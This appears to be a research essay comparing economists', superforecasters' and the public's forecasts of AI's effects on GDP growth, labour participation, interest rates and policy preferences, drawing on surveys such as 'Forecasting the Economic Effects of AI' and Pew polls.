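Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probabilities and found about a 14% chance that labour force participation would fall below 45% if AI progress is rapid. That would be equivalent to more than 45 million adults leaving today's labour force. The economists give rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance, so this scenario alone contributes about a 2% chance of such a collapse.

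The pooled forecasts combine two quite different outlooks. If AI progress is rapid, about a quarter of the economists expect growth of at least 5% a year by 2030. Their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 is 46.6%, compared with 58% for the other economists. The gap is much wider among superforecasters. The ten who expect fast growth forecast participation of 30%, while the rest forecast 59%. The superforecasters' published median of 54.6% falls between the two groups' forecasts and represents neither well.

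Respondents who expect little growth think most people will keep their jobs, while those who expect a boom think far more people will stop working. Hardly anyone forecasts a large boom with no effect on employment.

### Why big advances in AI add so little growth

Economists give moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61%, yet their overall growth forecast is barely above the 2.4% a year of the previous five years. Their answers are at least consistent. Weighting their median forecast for each scenario by its probability gives

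38.6% × 2.0% + 47.4% × 2.6% + 14.0% × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

They would forecast growth of only 3.3% even if they were certain of rapid AI progress, so doubt about whether it will happen doesn't explain their low forecasts.

Timing partly explains the 2030 forecast. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast covers the five years ending at the start of 2030. AI that arrives at the end of a decade can't do much for growth earlier in it, so 3.3% looks reasonable, or even a little high.

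In their written answers, economists most often pointed to slow adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little by 2030, but it doesn't explain their growth forecasts for the late 2040s well, because businesses would by then have had at least fourteen years to use the technology. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect generative AI to assist with 62% of all working hours by 2050, up from about 3% in 2024. Superforecasters expect only 33%, so slow adoption explains their growth forecast better.

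Ageing and lower immigration also reduce growth because fewer people work. But in the rapid scenario, machines do much of what the missing workers would have done, at no greater cost. The shortage of workers should then matter less over time, and it would give firms another reason to automate.

Energy, chips and construction limit how fast AI can spread over the next few years, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. These limits are much weaker over two decades. If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect it to use 15% of American electricity in 2050, which is a lot of power but possible to supply.

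Some economists also mentioned trade wars, climate change, unrest and the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe. These could cancel out a good deal of growth, though nobody can say how much. Others doubted that a rich country could keep growing by 10% or more a year, since none ever has. That is a fair argument against 10%, but it is little help in judging whether 3.5% or 7% is more likely.

Weak demand could also hold back productivity. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, simulates several paths for AI in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. In one, a shortage of customers stalls productivity even though AI keeps improving.

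### Does 3.5% fit a world of advanced AI?

The bottleneck arithmetic from earlier gives a rough test of the economists' forecasts. They expect the economy to grow by about 3.4% a year from 2025 to 2050 if progress is rapid and by 2.0% if it is slow, which would make the economy about 40% larger in 2050 in the rapid case than in the slow one. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, free machines would raise output by 40% if they took over 29% of all tasks and the people they replaced produced nothing afterwards. If those people all moved to the remaining tasks, the machines would need to take over only 16%.

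(Real machines cost money, so the true shares would be somewhat higher. But the calculation also leaves out any faster progress from automated research, which would make them lower.)

In the scenario, AI can do most work by 2030 for no more than people charge. The median economist's forecast of 3.5% growth therefore implies that businesses will hand over less than a third of the economy's tasks in the following two decades. That could happen if laws protect jobs, customers insist on dealing with people, or robots stay scarce. Without such obstacles, 3.5% seems too low, and the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% is easier to believe.

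The survey's design may have lowered the answers. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents relied too heavily on the graphs of past data shown next to each question. Respondents may also have imagined a milder version of the rapid scenario than the one described, with good software and disappointing robots. Their written answers weakly support this, since those who departed from the scenario usually assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

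GDP could also understate the benefits of AI. If AI makes legal advice almost free, people may be much better off while spending less on it. But this doesn't make forecasts of 30% growth plausible, because growth that fast would require factories and robots to multiply as well as better software.

### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who forecast AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. On this view, Acemoglu's small estimates and Korinek's large ones come from similar economic reasoning but different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. If so, the disagreement should shrink as AI's capabilities become clearer.

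Karger and colleagues tested this by fitting a probability curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts. They then divided the total spread of possible outcomes, measured as variance, into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
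| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists' disagreement about how AI would affect growth to 2030 is about fifty times as large as their disagreement about AI itself. Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, whatever happens to AI, is larger than either.

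The method could have produced a result that supported Cunningham's view. The researchers give an invented example in which two forecasters put the chance of rapid AI progress at 40% and 10%, and both expect growth to be several percentage points higher if it happens. Here the difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of the spread in growth forecasts, and disagreement about the pace of AI progress matters more than disagreement about its effects.

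Economists who disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is still make similar growth forecasts, largely because they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. The middle half of economists give rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%. That 13-point difference in probability changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 percentage points.

Respondents gave low and high forecasts only overall and for the rapid-progress scenario, so the analysis had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. The split therefore counts any disagreement over which of those two will happen as disagreement about economics. A rough correction moves only a point or two of the spread, so it wouldn't reverse the result for 2030.

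The other problem is worse for 2050. The scenarios stop at 2030, and two economists who agree about that year can expect very different AI twenty years later. The split also counts this difference as economic disagreement, so much of the 39.7% for participation could be disagreement about the AI of the 2040s.

Cunningham's view does not easily explain why economists' median growth forecast stayed below 4% when researchers told them to assume machines that outperform people at most work. Korinek's models give 18% growth under assumptions that sound similar, so unless the economists ignored their instructions, they disagree with Korinek about economics.

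### What has changed since the survey

LEAP asked its panel a shorter version of the same questions in February 2026, as the main survey was closing. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance and its median superforecaster gave it 15%, compared with 10% for both groups in the main survey. Because the panels differ, the higher figures don't necessarily show that people changed their minds. Even with the higher chance of rapid progress, the LEAP economists' overall growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%.

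The slow scenario has since become much less likely, at least for thinking tasks. In that scenario, AI rarely solves difficult research problems in 2030, but AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. AI agents can already finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day, so they are close to meeting the scenario's standard for software four years early. But AI improves fastest in mathematics and programming, and the scenarios also require progress in robots, driving and business management. A panel in 2030 could still find the overall result moderate.

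By the economists' own numbers, this news should hardly change their growth forecast. If they moved the entire 38.6% probability they give slow progress to moderate progress, their overall forecast would rise from 2.5% to 2.7%. A larger increase would require a different view of how capable AI affects an economy, and better test scores won't change their view of that.

Economists expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61.0% at the start of 2030. By November 2026 it was 61.8%, half the expected fall in under two years. Retirements and tighter immigration may explain the fall without any effect from AI, but if it continues at this pace, the 2030 forecast will be too high. Unemployment is 4.0%, one percentage point below their 2030 forecast.

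### Other forecasters

A growth forecast of 2.5% is slightly high for a professional forecast. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine others for the late 2020s, published between September 2025 and March 2026. Eight of them, including those of Goldman Sachs, Deloitte, the International Monetary Fund and the Federal Reserve's policymakers, were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Only the White House budget office's forecast was higher, at 2.8%.

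The gap is larger for the late 2040s, for which the two available forecasts were 1.3% and 1.6%. An extra percentage point of growth every year is a big effect if it lasts. The surveyed economists therefore do expect AI to have an effect, but they expect it to offset the drag of an ageing population rather than transform the economy.

These forecasts aren't fully independent, since economists read each other's work and look at the same history. Financial markets are a different kind of check because investors lose money when they are wrong.

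### What interest rates might reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that if investors expected advanced AI soon, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. In either case, borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings.

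A standard approximation is

*r* = ρ + γ*g* + *p*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption per person, and *p* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that leaves no one alive to be repaid. γ measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as people get richer. If γ is 2, a common choice, raising expected growth from 2% to 3.5% increases the interest rate by 3 percentage points.

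The possibility of extreme outcomes also affects interest rates. Suppose investors saw a 50% chance that money would be worthless to them in 30 years, because they would be dead or have everything they wanted. They would pay half as much for a bond that pays out then, and its annual yield would be about 2.3 percentage points higher. If they saw the same chance of this in ten years, the yield on a ten-year bond would be about 7 points higher.

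When the argument first appeared, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were far too low to suggest that investors expected transformative AI soon, and Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" its arrival within ten years. If markets were wrong, anyone who expects advanced AI soon could profit by betting on higher rates. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

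Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies that the effect on rates depends on what growth consists of. If growth meant only more of the same food and clothes, an extra dollar in 2050 would be worth little. But if it brings treatments that add twenty healthy years to a life, people may want to save for them, which would hold rates down.

A more damaging reply is that AI could lower interest rates while raising growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the economist Caleb Maresca, whose model includes different kinds of household. When growth in his model rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. The gains go to people who own risky assets. Everyone else expects to do worse and wants safe bonds, which pushes bond prices up and interest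 rates down.

Recent evidence fits Maresca's model better than the original argument. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

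Thirty releases is a small sample, and other news moves bonds every day, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with those around randomly chosen dates, central bank meetings and technology conferences. They also checked that the pattern did not come from just one, two or three releases. The result mostly held up in these tests.

In the simplest model, where every household shares equally in growth, these falls in yields imply that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 points. If the effects of all 30 releases had lasted, expected growth would have fallen by almost 1.5 points. No published forecasts show a fall anywhere near that large. Either the falls in yields wore off, or the simple model is wrong and something like Maresca's account is right. AI might also lower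 yields by improving the public finances, which would make government debt safer.

If theory can't settle whether AI raises or lowers interest rates, low rates are weak evidence about when it will arrive. They do suggest that most bondholders don't expect a huge boom within a few years that makes nearly everyone rich. But low rates are consistent with both the economists' 2.5% forecast and a much faster transition in which the owners of capital take most of the gains.

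Investment spending may be more informative than bonds. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, which finds that the amounts large American technology companies are spending on AI make sense only if growth will be high, though with great uncertainty. Those companies could be wrong, but they are investing their own money in the expectation of faster growth than the median economist forecasts.

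## How expert and public expectations compare

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that majority is growing. The median economist expects growth and unemployment fairly close to today's. The surveys only partly support the conclusion that the public expects a much harder transition than experts do, because members of the public who forecast numbers give answers very close to the economists'.

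The surveys below cover questions such as how many jobs will disappear, how long displaced workers will take to find new ones, whether AI will do more good than harm, and which policies governments should adopt. None directly asks both experts and the public how difficult the transition will be.

### The same questions for both groups

The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions about the next 20 years. The experts were people who work on AI, not labour market specialists.

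| Over the next 20 years | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to more jobs | 5% | 19% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the country | 35% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| AI is very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |
| AI is very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |

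Experts and the public disagree most about whether AI will raise productivity, with a gap of 57 points. The gap is 25 points on whether AI will lead to job losses.

Experts and the public also agree on several occupations. In both groups, 73% expect fewer cashiers and about 60% expect fewer journalists. The public worries more about job losses among teachers, while experts are more likely to expect fewer lawyers (38%, against 23% of the public) and fewer truck drivers (62% against 33%). Experts seem readier to think that other jobs will replace those lost, since about a third expect little change in the total number of jobs, but they aren't generally more optimistic about which jobs will survive.

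The public has become more pessimistic since then. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that 71% of American adults expected fewer jobs in June 2026. The share rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73% in two years. Entry-level jobs in exposed occupations have become scarcer for this group, so their experience may have contributed to the change.

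Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expect fewer jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. It's odd that the figure is higher for a shorter period, but the answer options may explain it, since 14% of June respondents said they weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 83% expected fewer jobs.

Pessimism about AI's effect on jobs is also common outside the United States. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) describes an international survey in which the United States was the third most pessimistic country. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that in most of the nine countries it covers, a majority expects AI to destroy more jobs than it creates.

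Fewer people fear for their own job. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports on a survey of more than 60,000 people in 61 countries, in which 36% worried that AI could replace their job and 46% did not. Excluding the 14% who weren't in the workforce, about 42% were worried.

### When the public forecasts numbers

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* put its questions to 401 members of the public as well as to economists. The first row of the table gives averages and the rest give medians:

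| | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 18.1% | 14.0% |
| GDP growth per year, late 2020s | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth per year, late 2040s | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| The same, after rapid AI progress | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, after rapid AI progress | 57.7% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 75% | 75% |
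| The same, after rapid AI progress | 80% | 80% |

The public is a little more optimistic than the economists about long-run growth, and clearly more optimistic about participation. In today's adult population, a fall in participation from 62% to 60% would mean about 5 million fewer workers, while the economists' forecast would mean about 10 million fewer. (Ageing accounts for part of both.)

The two groups disagree sharply about where displaced workers might go. If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect care and service occupations to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050. The public expects them to shrink to 42%, and no other group in the survey expects a decline. These occupations could absorb redundant office workers in the economists' forecast, but perhaps not in the public's. This is hard to reconcile with the public's milder forecast for participation, though medians from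 separate questions don't have to be consistent.

These 401 people, recruited online and paid $30 or $40 each, aren't typical Americans. The graphs of past data may have swayed them as much as they did the experts. The medians for growth, participation and wealth come from only 226 to 261 of them.

LEAP's public sample is also more optimistic than Pew's. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a question nearly identical to Pew's about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years. Among its experts, 57.5% expected a positive effect, almost the same share as in the Pew survey. But 42.0% of its public sample also expected one, compared with 17% of Pew's.

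This sample expects less of AI than the experts do. On the scale where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8, its members put AI in 2040 at 7.25 on average, and the experts put it at 8.06. The sample's median date for AI that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks is 2037, while the experts' is 2030. The public's date looks late, given how fast the record for such tasks has been rising.

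### Eight months to find new work

In August 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Korinek and colleagues, asking them for the inputs to an economic forecast instead of the forecast itself. Respondents said when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, ranging from routine business emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They also said how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save and whether it would work alone.

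The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. They expect people to use it for 40% of the work it can do, and to finish a suitable task in about a third less time. Respondents disagree widely about the time saved, with about 30% thinking AI saves none on such tasks and 49% thinking it at least halves the time.

The fifth question comes closest to measuring how hard the transition will be. After being told that people who lose a job normally take about three months to find another, respondents estimated how long someone who loses a job to AI in 2030 would need to find one in a new occupation. The median answer was about eight months, and the middle half of answers ran from roughly five to twenty months.

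The comparison with three months probably exaggerates how much of the delay is due to AI, because finding a job in a new occupation is harder than finding another job of the same kind. Eight months is still a pessimistic answer by the standards of the economists who built the model. Their substantial scenario corresponds to a little over six months on the same scale, and their extreme scenario to almost thirteen.

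Korinek and colleagues took the responses of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030 and ran them through their model. The median results for that year were 5.3% growth and 4.6% unemployment, and the middle half of the growth figures ran from 3% to 10%. The model calculated these figures from the responses; respondents did not predict them directly.

The growth figure also depends on which of two conflicting poll answers one believes. The answer of six tasks out of eight implies that AI could do 71% of office work, but office workers in the same poll said AI could handle tasks that take up only 27% of their own hours. People seem to expect AI to be able to do a larger share of other people's office work than of their own. Replacing 71% with 27% cuts the direct productivity gain in the model from about 4.6% to 1.8%, which is between the modest and substantial scenarios.

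Members of the public who forecast growth directly expect 2.4% a year, while answers about the factors behind growth imply 5.3%. The samples and periods differ, since 2.4% is a five-year average and 5.3% covers only the last year before 2030. But few people who think AI will soon do most office tasks are likely to have worked out what that would do to GDP. The 5.3% figure is the growth that would follow if the public were right about AI and the model were right about the economy, rather than the growth people expect.

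### Growth without jobs

The polls may be gloomier than the calm forecasts because people expect AI to make the country richer but don't expect a share of the money. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October poll of more than 7,300 adults that fits this explanation well. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 percentage points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by about 30 points on whether it would create more jobs.

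Common Dreams' *Majority of Workers Say AI Will Make Jobs Harder* reports a poll by Ipsos and Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank. More than half of the workers polled said that AI in workplaces would only or mostly benefit owners and executives, while just 6% said it would benefit workers.

This explanation is only partly right. In the 2025 comparison, 21% of the public expected AI to be good for "the economy", which doesn't suggest optimism about its aggregate effects. People may take the phrase to mean jobs and household bills, in which case they would answer a question about growth more positively, but the surveys don't test this.

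Experts are also no less worried than the public about inequality. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked both groups about AI's effects by 2040 and found that 70% of its experts expected a mostly negative effect on wealth inequality, compared with 37% of the public. The public was more pessimistic about employment opportunities, with 55% expecting a mostly negative effect, compared with 43% of experts. The experts weren't a representative sample, but the wealth forecasts also show no greater optimism among experts, since the public and the economists gave identical medians for 2050.

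The public's pessimism is therefore mainly about work. Some of the remaining difference may come from how people judge an outcome rather than what they expect. Two people can both expect slightly faster growth, several million fewer workers and a richer top tenth, yet disagree about whether that would be progress.

### Why the groups differ

Question wording explains much of the gap between the opinion polls and the forecasts. In Pew Research Center's (2026) jobs question, people can choose "more jobs", "fewer jobs", "not much difference" or "not sure". Someone who expects 1% fewer jobs therefore gives the same answer as someone who expects half to disappear. An economist who expects participation to fall to 58.3% could also choose "fewer jobs".

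Answers also depend on whose job the question is about. While 71% of Americans expect fewer jobs in the country, Konduparty (2026) reports a June poll in which 53% worried that AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work.

Other changes in wording make little difference. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. It asked about AI's effect on society instead of on the United States (Pew Research Center, *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative*, 2026). Of those surveyed, 16% expected a positive effect and 40% a negative one (Tech Newsday, *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*, 2026), close to the earlier 17% and 35%.

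Experts and the public gave very different answers even to identical questions, so wording can't explain that gap. The choice of experts explains a little of it. Among the experts in the 2025 comparison, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country, and the overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters were men. If half had been women, the figure would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public would have shrunk from 39 points to 33. Choosing a broader group of experts doesn't remove the gap either, since LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists and are as positive as those in the earlier sample.

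Self-interest may not fully explain why AI experts are positive about AI, even though they earn their living from it. The most positive group in LEAP's survey was the superforecasters, at 69.8%, and their careers don't generally depend on AI. Self-interest may still play a part, since experts at private companies were somewhat more positive than those at universities (63% compared with 55%).

Self-interest in a broader sense does seem to matter. In the Ipsos poll, about 40% of workers earning at least $100,000 expected AI to make their jobs better and easier, more than twice the share among those earning under $50,000. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives an extreme case from a poll of 1,334 Anthropic employees. They expect AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, compared with 28% among American workers, yet 95% expect the company to employ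 more people within a year, which makes such AI easier to welcome.

In that poll, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) also found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment. The link is about equally strong among Anthropic's staff and American workers, so the two groups seem to disagree mostly about how much work AI will do and much less about how that would affect employment.

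Economists showed the opposite pattern, disagreeing far more about AI's effects than about its progress. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic's staff and American workers are 47 points apart on how much of their own work AI will be able to do, whereas most economists agree that rapid progress is fairly unlikely. The methods also differ. The economists forecast outcomes for fixed scenarios, while Sacher and colleagues compared answers across people.

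The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI worry less about it. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, but the share who think AI does more harm than good also rose, from 31% to 39% between 2025 and 2026. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* covers an Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans in which worry about job losses rose with education. Daily users of AI at work worried much less, but they may have liked AI to begin with.

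Experts do know some specific things that most people don't. The clearest case is truck driving, where people who follow driverless vehicles have good reason to think jobs are at risk. In this case, though, better information makes experts more pessimistic than the public.

Distrust of institutions is a more likely explanation. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, and they were especially likely to expect job losses. Only 27% of Americans in Gallup's survey had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, and only 15% in Anthropic's trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about it. Someone who doubts that anyone will share the gains or help those who lose out has good reason to dislike a forecast that would reassure an economist.

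People could also be losing trust in the government because they expect it to let AI take their jobs. And experts aren't more trusting than the public on every issue. In the 2025 comparison, 61% of experts thought AI would harm elections, compared with 50% of the public. Distrust probably contributes to the gap in expectations about jobs, but none of these polls shows how much.

The public's answers depend heavily on the type of survey panel. In LEAP's public sample, 42% expect a positive effect, compared with 17% in the earlier survey. The gap is hard to explain by differences in the answer options, because those should have changed the experts' answers as well. The passage of time doesn't explain it either, since other polls show the public becoming more negative. LEAP's members agreed to answer questions about AI every month, so they are probably more interested in AI than most people.

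Thinking regularly about AI might also change people's minds. LEAP's public sample shows little sign of this, as its average rating of AI's importance rose by only 0.07 of a level in nine months. But that rating measures how much people think AI will matter, not whether they think it will be good, so it is weak evidence that the difference comes from who joined. Ordinary polls are the better source for the opinions of the whole country, even though the panels get more careful answers.

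### What each group wants governments to do

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also asked each group whether the United States should adopt six policies, with at most minor changes:

| Policy | Public | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, up to $25,000 a year for two years | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months | 64.0% | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% |
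| A guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 57.1% | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% |
| A tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 55.2% | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| A universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 47.9% | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% |
| Federal spending on AI of 0.4% of GDP a year | 44.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% |

The groups largely agree about helping people who lose their jobs. They disagree about programmes for everyone, especially the job guarantee, which has four times as much support among the public as among economists. The economists are almost evenly divided on a universal basic income, with 38.2% against it and 37.4% in favour. Among the public, 30.3% are against it.

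These preferences don't closely match the forecasts. Economists liked a job guarantee least, even though they predicted it would raise labour force participation more than any other policy on the list, by 1 percentage point in 2030, or by 2 points if AI progresses rapidly. A clear majority supported better unemployment benefits, which economists expected to have no effect on growth or participation. Cost, fairness and doubts about how well a government would run a programme evidently matter a lot.

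Support for intervention is therefore a poor measure of how hard people expect the transition to be. A voter may want a job guarantee because she expects mass unemployment, or because she would want one even without AI. The policy descriptions also included how the government would pay. A 15% tax on all goods and services would fund the basic income, and some economists gave the tax as a reason to oppose it.

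The survey measured support without specifying how fast AI would progress, so the economists were presumably answering for the fairly normal economy they expect. Some wrote that programmes like the one they favoured most might not keep up if AI advanced faster than people could retrain.
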